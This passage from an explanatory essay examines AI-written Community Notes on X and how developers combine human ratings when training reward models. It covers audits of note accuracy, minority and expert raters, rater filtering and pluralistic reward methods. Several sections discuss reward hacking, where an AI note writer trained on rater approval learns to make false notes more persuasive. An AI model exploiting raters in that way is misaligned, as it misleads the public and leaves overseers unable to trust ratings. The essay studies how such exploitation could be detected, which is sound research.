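That paper measures success by displayed notes, views and ratings, all of which depend on the raters' approval. We would expect approval to rise if the AI wrote better notes, but also if it learned to exploit the raters. Suppose a writer proposes 900 accurate notes and 100 false ones, and X displays 10% of the accurate notes and 5% of the false ones. X then displays 95 notes, of which about 5% are false. If the writer makes its false notes more persuasive, so that X displays 20% of them, X displays 110 notes, of which 18% are false. The writer's success rate rises from 9.5% to 11%, and its quota may rise too.

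Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But the study was done before X allowed AI writers, so it can't show whether the notes that raters approve have remained accurate since.

They also report that 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI-written notes, and infer that human writers saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. That may be true of some posts, but perhaps nobody had the time or knowledge to write a note on others. Either way, raters of those notes had no human-written notes to compare them with.

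The newsletter Indicator has criticised the growing share of notes that comes from a few bots and the people who run them. Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI". The ratings support his claim, although readers can also value notes that are wrong.

### What raters liked about an untrained AI writer

Li and Bakker's study is a useful comparison because they never trained their AI writer on ratings. The writer used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether a note was needed and write it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it posted 1,614 notes on X. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. They work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran their own system, so the study is independent of the Community Writer, but it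 isn't entirely independent of X because both had co-written the 2025 paper with X's staff.

Centrist raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. The gap was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. Yet X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing, because AI writers have to wait until enough users have flagged a post. Their notes therefore arrived later and got a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the penalty in the scoring formula lowers the helpfulness scores of notes with few ratings.

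To correct for this, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a slightly higher average helpfulness score, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes. When the same person had rated both an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal in 71% of cases, the AI note was rated higher in 16%, and the human note in 13%.

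Raters can also select reasons for their rating. These are the shares of ratings that gave each reason, averaged over posts with both kinds of note:

| Reason given | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Among raters with something good to say* | | |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| *Among raters with something bad to say* | | |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
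| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI notes did better on sources and tone, but raters who had some criticism were about as likely to call an AI note incorrect as a human one. The difference between 24.0% and 22.6% could easily be chance. We would expect this result if the AI notes were better presented but no more accurate. However, the AI notes drew proportionately fewer critical raters, so the share of all raters who thought them incorrect was probably a little lower than for human notes. The percentages also leave out any error that fooled the rater.

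To measure the reliability of sources without depending on the raters, Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources for accuracy. The AI's sources scored 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for the human writers' sources, and a second set of expert ratings gave a similar result. The raters who praised the AI's sources were thus responding to a real difference. But a reliable website can still be a poor source for a particular claim, and more than 40% of the AI's links and 60% of the human writers' links weren't in Media Bias/Fact Check.

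This makes exploitation a less obvious explanation for the Community Writer's success. If an AI writer can outscore people without any training on raters' ratings, some of CN Grok's lead probably comes from the same ordinary strengths, such as thorough searching and a calm tone. Li and Bakker's system was still partly shaped to please raters, though. They spent a month refining it, asked it to find sources from across the political spectrum so that more people would accept its notes, and filtered the results with the same small model that the Community Writer uses to choose between drafts.

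### Feedback on wording and on facts

Another set of AI notes gives some idea of what raises ratings. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions produced by early May.

Revised notes generally had higher helpfulness scores than the first versions. The score rose by about 0.085 more than it otherwise would have when Grok adopted a suggestion that challenged the note's main claim, and by 0.081 more when it adopted one about formatting or wording. Whether the suggestion came with a link or could otherwise be checked made no clear difference.

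So raters seem to have rewarded better wording about as much as changes to the substance. That is a reason to take helpfulness hacking seriously, but not a strong one, because the estimates come from only 285 revisions and the suggestions weren't assigned at random. And a note with the right facts but confusing wording does deserve a better score once the wording is fixed.

X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. De and colleagues think a shortage of ratings was an important cause. The people who rated collaborative notes were unusually experienced, averaging 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes. They were also more polarised. Their approval may not predict how the wider group of contributors would have rated the notes.

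### How fact-checkers could tell the difference

Neither Miller and colleagues nor De and colleagues checked whether the notes were true, and Li and Bakker only graded the websites. An accuracy audit would need people to check each claim against evidence, preferably without knowing who wrote the note or how raters had scored it. They would need more time than a volunteer usually spends, because a fact-checker with only two minutes may be fooled by the same exploit as a volunteer who spends one.

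The Community Writer's setup already suits such an audit. When drafts from both CN Grok and Grok 4.20 passed all the checks, the system normally submitted only CN Grok's, but on a randomly chosen 10% of posts it could submit both. Fact-checkers could compare the two notes on each of these posts. CN Grok had extra training on what people found helpful, while Grok 4.20 worked from a prompt. If CN Grok's notes got better ratings and were at least as accurate, the training probably taught it to write better notes, but if the higher-rated notes contained more errors, it probably taught the model to exploit the raters.

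Auditing only about 430 notes from each model would usually be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. The system submitted notes on more than 37,000 posts in four weeks, so a random tenth of posts might supply that many quickly, depending on how often both drafts passed.

The comparison would still miss errors that the two models share, including any that come from the selection process. Models that predict what raters will like would already have selected both notes, and might score a well-written false note above a clumsy accurate one. To check for this, the fact-checkers would also have to examine a sample of the drafts that the system rejected, which raters on X never see.

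## What is lost when minority ratings are outvoted or down-weighted

A fact-checker can use evidence besides the ratings to tell a persuasive false note from an accurate one, but a rule for combining ratings uses only the ratings. If the rule withholds reward from outputs that only two in five raters approve, it will reject exploits, but also good answers that suit only that many raters.

### Two outputs with identical labels

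Suppose five raters judge two replies. One cites an invented study, which fools raters 4 and 5. The other is a condolence letter that mentions God. Raters 4 and 5, who are religious, sincerely prefer it to a secular letter, and the other three don't.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with an invented study | Reject | Reject | Reject | Approve | Approve |
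| Religious letter of condolence | Reject | Reject | Reject | Approve | Approve |

A majority vote rejects both replies, and a rule that requires only two approvals accepts both. Any other rule that uses only these labels must also treat the replies alike, even if it accounts for who gave each label, because the same two raters approve both. A longer record of labels may not show why raters 4 and 5 side against the others. Even after hundreds of comparisons, the reason could be a shared faith or a shared tendency to trust citations too easily.

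*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a method keeps only one winning response per prompt, the result doesn't show whether a losing response was bad or was acceptable to people with a different outlook.

Reliability weighting can also reduce a dissenter's influence on unrelated questions. Suppose a rater agrees with the panel's verdict on 90% of ordinary comparisons but on only 10% of those about religion, which make up 30% of the total. If the developer treats the verdicts as true, the rater's measured accuracy is 66%. Their log-odds weight is then 0.66, even on questions of fact, instead of the 2.20 that 90% accuracy would give.

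### How much disagreement is legitimate

Much of the disagreement in preference data doesn't seem to come from mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets used in the RGPO experiments. The analysis found that raters disagreed on over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. Many of the splits that RGPO resolved with the Dawid-Skene model may therefore have had no single true label.

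Raters can also agree about what a post says but disagree about where one label ends and the next begins. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that raters labelled hateful, offensive or normal. They found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive", compared with the 33.3% expected if disagreement were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels.

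In a version of the abstract for the ICML conference, Muhumuza and colleagues say that these raters hold different values about where hate begins. In the paper itself, they say only that the pattern is consistent with different thresholds. The weaker claim is safer, because careless raters would probably also confuse neighbouring labels. With only three raters per post, as in HateXplain, it is hard to tell a different threshold from a mistake.

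A small language model trained on the majority labels was about 80% accurate on posts that raters agreed about and 58% on disputed ones. A model trained on the raters' vote shares had the same drop, and one that predicted each rater separately had a larger drop of 28 points. But accuracy is an awkward measure for disputed posts because it requires a correct label, which is what the raters disagree about. The models' confidence is more informative. The majority-label model, whose training data didn't record the raters' disagreement, had an average confidence of 0.71 when it was wrong near the boundary, compared with 0.50 for the model that predicted each rater.

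Voting can also make some kinds of judgement rarer. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) studied 20,000 posts that raters had sorted into kinds of sexism. It compared the majority's label for each post with the label that the fewest raters chose. Five kinds that are easy to overlook, including backhanded compliments and dehumanisation, made up 26.13% of the minority labels but 10.88% of the majority ones. When an expert decided the label, they made up 12.02%.

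Part of that gap is automatic, because picking the least popular label favours rare categories even when raters choose at random. To check for noise, an expert read 100 disputed posts from a second dataset and judged 69% of the disagreements valid, meaning that a logical reason could justify the minority's label. Majority voting therefore discarded a defensible label in those cases and an apparent mistake in most of the others.

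### Safety ratings from diverse groups

Disagreements about safety are easier to study when many people rate the same item. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced chatbot conversations that each have many safety ratings, along with details of every rater's background. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), one part of the dataset has 350 conversations, 123 raters and 43,050 ratings, so every rater judged every conversation. If 40% of raters call a conversation unsafe, the standard error of that share is about 4 percentage points with 123 raters and about 22 with five.

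The same paper found that demographic details predicted ratings less well in DICES than in the other datasets it examined. But a group can agree with everyone else on most items and still object to a few that matter to it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted rules to each group's safety labels. For most demographic groups, some rules flagged items that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant) likewise found that existing ways of combining safety ratings erase differences between people who belong to different combinations of groups.

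In most of these studies, the outvoted raters object to something that the majority accepts. An exploit is rewarded only if a minority's approval counts, so a developer can give weight to minority objections without rewarding exploits. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's model, which would then also flag anything that any of those groups considers harmful. This would protect people harmed by the majority's choice, but it wouldn't help raters 4 and 5, who want a letter that the others reject.

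### Approved answers that don't win

Chua and colleagues showed 20 Malaysians questions about subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three AI-written responses. Three participants judged the responses to each question and could accept any number of them. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants. On those questions, a method that kept only one response would have discarded at least one that had majority rather than minority support.

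The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural difference than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more majority-backed responses. The figure mostly measures how readily people accept an answer when they don't have to choose between answers.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence. All three participants accepted a response that gave practical advice on whether a private company should use Malay. Two also accepted a response about national identity, because it explained the tension between the national language and office habits. Chua and colleagues give a simpler example, the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore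 to form Malaysia.

### When the minority is affected or expert

Raters in the minority sometimes have a better claim to be right than the majority. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that if a statement may demean a group, its members are usually well placed to judge the harm, because they suffer it and probably know most about it. But they rarely have much say on a randomly chosen panel. If a group makes up 10% of the rater pool, 59% of five-person panels will include none of its members, and fewer than 1% will have a majority from the group.

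Fleisig and colleagues built a system to estimate what those missing raters would say. One model predicts which group a text targets. Another uses a person's demographic details and answers to a short survey about online life to predict how offensive that person would rate the text, from 0 to 4. The average error in predicting the combined rating of raters from the targeted group was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were.

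The system named the targeted groups exactly in 58 of 100 test cases and at least partly in 81. The researchers suggest using it to send disputed texts to human moderators, but warn against using it instead of recruiting people from the affected groups. The system can predict that a group will disagree, but not whether the group is right.

Expertise is a different reason to defer to a minority, because an expert's claim can often be checked. Suppose a parent asks about a painkiller for their child, and one of two replies gives the adult dose. Rater 5, a pharmacist, notices the mistake. The other four raters prefer that reply because it is warmer than the correct one.

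| | Correct reply | Reply with the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1–4 | 7 each | 8 each |
| Rater 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Mean | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Trimmed mean, one rating off each end | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 7 | 8 |
| Votes | 1 | 4 |

This reverses the result from the first panel of five. The mean now gives the correct choice because it reflects how strongly the pharmacist objects, while the vote, the median and the trimmed mean discard the only informed rating. With log-odds weights, the pharmacist could overrule four raters who each have an accuracy of 0.7 only if the pharmacist's estimated accuracy were above about 0.97. The Dawid-Skene model might never produce such an estimate, because whenever the pharmacist alone finds a flaw, the other four labels count as evidence that the pharmacist is wrong.

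A developer could instead have a specialist review every reply that any rater strongly objects to. Suppose 20 replies in 1,000 contain a flaw that the pharmacist always catches, and each of the five raters wrongly objects to 5% of sound replies. The specialist would have to read about 242 replies to find the 20 bad ones. That much extra review may be justified for medical advice, but probably not for restaurant recommendations.

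### Removing inconsistent raters

Some developers remove unreliable raters before combining ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rating often expresses no stable preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one rater scored the same friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

They measured the effect of removing inconsistent raters on PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The method works as follows:

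1. Three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers keep only the assignments on which all three agree.
2. For each rater and theme with at least five ratings, they calculate how much that rater's scores vary within the theme.
3. They divide this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A result near 1 means that the rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes.
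4. They divide raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five raters. 17 prompts changed classification when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 did when they came only from the less consistent half. If PluriHarms has 150 prompts, 17 is about 11% of them, and only the two counts together come close to 18.6%. Removing the less consistent half may therefore change fewer classifications than the reported 18.6%.

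Removing the less consistent half of the 97 raters disproportionately excludes people with permissive opinions. The consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Because the halves are about equal in size, removing the inconsistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. No demographic group was noticeably more likely to be removed. Race, sex, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, although a sample of this size could miss small effects.

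The measure may explain part of this pattern. A rater who gives 10 to a question about avoiding an overdose and 90 to a request for a drug recipe will look less consistent than one who gives every question about drugs a 90, even though the first rater draws the more useful distinction. Some permissive raters may have been careless, and others may have judged each prompt on its merits. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the permissive raters would improve a reward model.

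### Telling fooled raters from dissenters

A developer needs more than the original labels to tell an exploit from a sincere minority preference. The following table shows how, ideally, three kinds of rater who approved an output might answer further questions.

| | Fooled rater | Dissenting rater | Careless rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the facts and rates again | Withdraws approval | Keeps it | Changes at random |
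| Rates again after living with the result | Withdraws approval if the harm has appeared | Keeps it | Changes at random |
| Gives a reason | Relies on a false claim | Names a taste or value | Gives a vague reason |
| Rates the same item again | Same answer | Same answer | Changes at random |
| Rates other topics | Approves where the same trick appears | Approves where the same value is at stake | Shows no pattern |

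Disclosing the facts to raters should be the most direct way to separate those who were fooled from those who dissent. Suppose that after learning the facts, a fooled rater keeps approving 20% of the time and a dissenter 90% of the time. The two raters who approved a reply are then 64 times as likely to both withdraw their approval if they were fooled as if they were dissenting, and about 20 times as likely to both keep it if they were dissenting as if they were fooled. The 20% and 90% rates are assumptions, because published tests of this kind on preference data are hard to find.

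The main drawback of disclosure is that somebody must already know what is wrong with the output. Raters may also accept any correction that sounds official. A developer could measure this by showing some raters a false correction to a sound answer, then telling them the truth afterwards. PRISM raters sometimes changed their scores a lot without new information, so a control group should rate the output again with no disclosure.

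Delayed ratings don't require the developer to know the flaw in advance. But they miss harm that users never discover. For example, someone who takes up gambling because a chatbot suggested it may still be enjoying it a week later. Delay also slows training, and the users who return to give a second rating may differ from those who don't. There seems to be no direct test of whether later ratings separate exploits from minority tastes.

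**Stated reasons** have more evidence behind them. Chua and colleagues collected a written reason for every rating, and some described a coherent view that the winning answer didn't express. In the sexism study, the expert had to work out what might justify each label. Pandya and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 make the same judgements, and it agreed with the expert 87% of the time. But a label may have been a slip even if someone can justify it afterwards. A rater's reason is more useful if it contains something a fact-checker can test, such as "it cites a good study". If each reason takes 30 seconds to write, having five raters explain each of 10,000 comparisons adds over 400 hours of work.

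Repeating questions is much cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, would add 5% to 10% to the cost of collecting ratings. Like the consistency check that Liu and colleagues proposed, this would catch raters who answer at random but not those who are fooled. Rewording a question is a slightly different test. When pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, and one rater scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

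Patterns across topics can show that a disagreement isn't random. Fleisig and colleagues predicted individual ratings better when they knew the raters' backgrounds and views, so some differences between raters persist from one text to the next. But a tendency to be fooled can persist too. A rater who trusts invented citations in medicine may also trust them in law. Ghafouri and colleagues found that consistency varied more between themes than between raters, so a developer would need a separate record for each theme, with enough labels in each.

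### Training on every rating

A developer who can't run these tests can still avoid discarding the minority's labels. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 AI responses to prompts about gender. Most responses had about three raters, and raters disagreed on 85% of them. To compare ways of handling the disagreement, the researchers trained seven language models with DPO on all the ratings, majority labels, averages, one rater's labels, or only unanimous cases.

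Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority labels. But the full set had roughly three times as many ratings as responses, so part of the gain may have come from more training examples. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models served minority tastes better.

Even if the reward model learns the size of a minority correctly, the trained policy may rarely produce what that minority prefers. Suppose 40% of raters prefer the religious letter, the rest prefer the secular one, and the starting model writes both equally often. The Bradley-Terry model gives the secular letter a reward 0.41 higher. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1, the policy writes the religious letter 40% of the time. If the weight is 0.1, equivalent to multiplying the reward by 10 as in the earlier examples, it writes the religious letter less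 than 2% of the time. An exploit preferred by 40% of raters would become equally rare, so weakening the penalty suppresses such exploits and minority tastes together.

### Juries, clusters and sets of reward models

Other methods predict how different people would judge an output, so developers can decide later whose judgement to use. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trained models to predict each rater's labels, and these models matched or outperformed ordinary ones on seven subjective tasks. Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022, which also predicts individual raters' judgements. A developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system returns the jury's predicted verdict and the spread of opinion.

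*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on labelling, recommends using juries to see how different groups would judge the same content. Fleisig and colleagues object that the person choosing the jury may not know which group a text affects, or may pick jurors who will confirm their own view. A jury can also contain a larger share of susceptible people than the full set of raters. If an exploit fools 20% of all raters but half of one group, it will fool a majority of a five-person jury 6% of the time when jurors are drawn from everyone, and 50% of the time when they are drawn from that group.

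Grouping raters by how often they agree is riskier still. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trained one model for each such cluster. These models predicted labels better than models trained on majority votes or on individual raters, and used fewer resources than one model per rater. But people who fall for the same exploit agree with each other, so clustering tends to put them in the same group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 raters are susceptible, and 180 of them end up in a cluster of 300. The exploit fools 60% of that cluster and wins the majority vote in 68% of five-person panels drawn from it. A model that accurately predicts the cluster's approval would reward the exploit.

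Sets of reward models have a similar weakness. In the pairwise calibrated rewards that Halpern, Micha and colleagues proposed, the share of reward models that prefer an output matches the share of raters who do. If 40% of raters prefer an exploit, so will 40% of the reward models. The other 60% can still outvote them if the developer averages or polls the set. But if the developer trains a separate policy for each reward model, several policies will be trained on a model that prefers the exploit, with no other model's score to offset that preference. Similarly, users who never saw the therapy chatbot's replies to gullible users could not object to them.

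Grouping raters by a trait unrelated to their susceptibility avoids this. If a developer divides raters by preferred language and 20% of each group is susceptible, a vote within each group still rejects the exploit 94% of the time. The developer can also separate questions of fact from questions of taste, using everyone's ratings or a fact-checker to judge whether a reply is accurate, then letting each group choose only among the replies that pass. A reply citing the invented study would then be rejected for everyone, while religious users could still get the letter they prefer.

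This depends on asking raters separate questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rating specific qualities one at a time when a reply has both strengths and weaknesses. In Ali and colleagues' data, raters judged 20.8% of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic as well, a conflict that a single overall score would hide. Separate questions won't help when people disagree about whether something is a matter of fact, as they might about a letter that says the dead are in heaven.

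Groups that differ in values may also have different weaknesses. Ali and colleagues found that members of each demographic group they studied agreed only modestly about what was toxic, so even when a group has its own model, its majority can outvote minorities within it.

Sometimes one output can serve everyone, as when a chatbot explains both dates for Malaysia's independence. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker and Chadwick, 2022) describes a model trained to write statements that a divided group would accept. It used a reward model to predict each member's approval. People preferred its best statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' views, those members were more likely to dissent from the result.

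When a developer has to choose a single answer, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissents. The developer would keep each minority label with a record of who gave it and why. If a later fact-check shows that a pharmacist in the minority was right about a child's painkiller dose, the developer can correct the training data and restore the weight given to the pharmacist's ratings.
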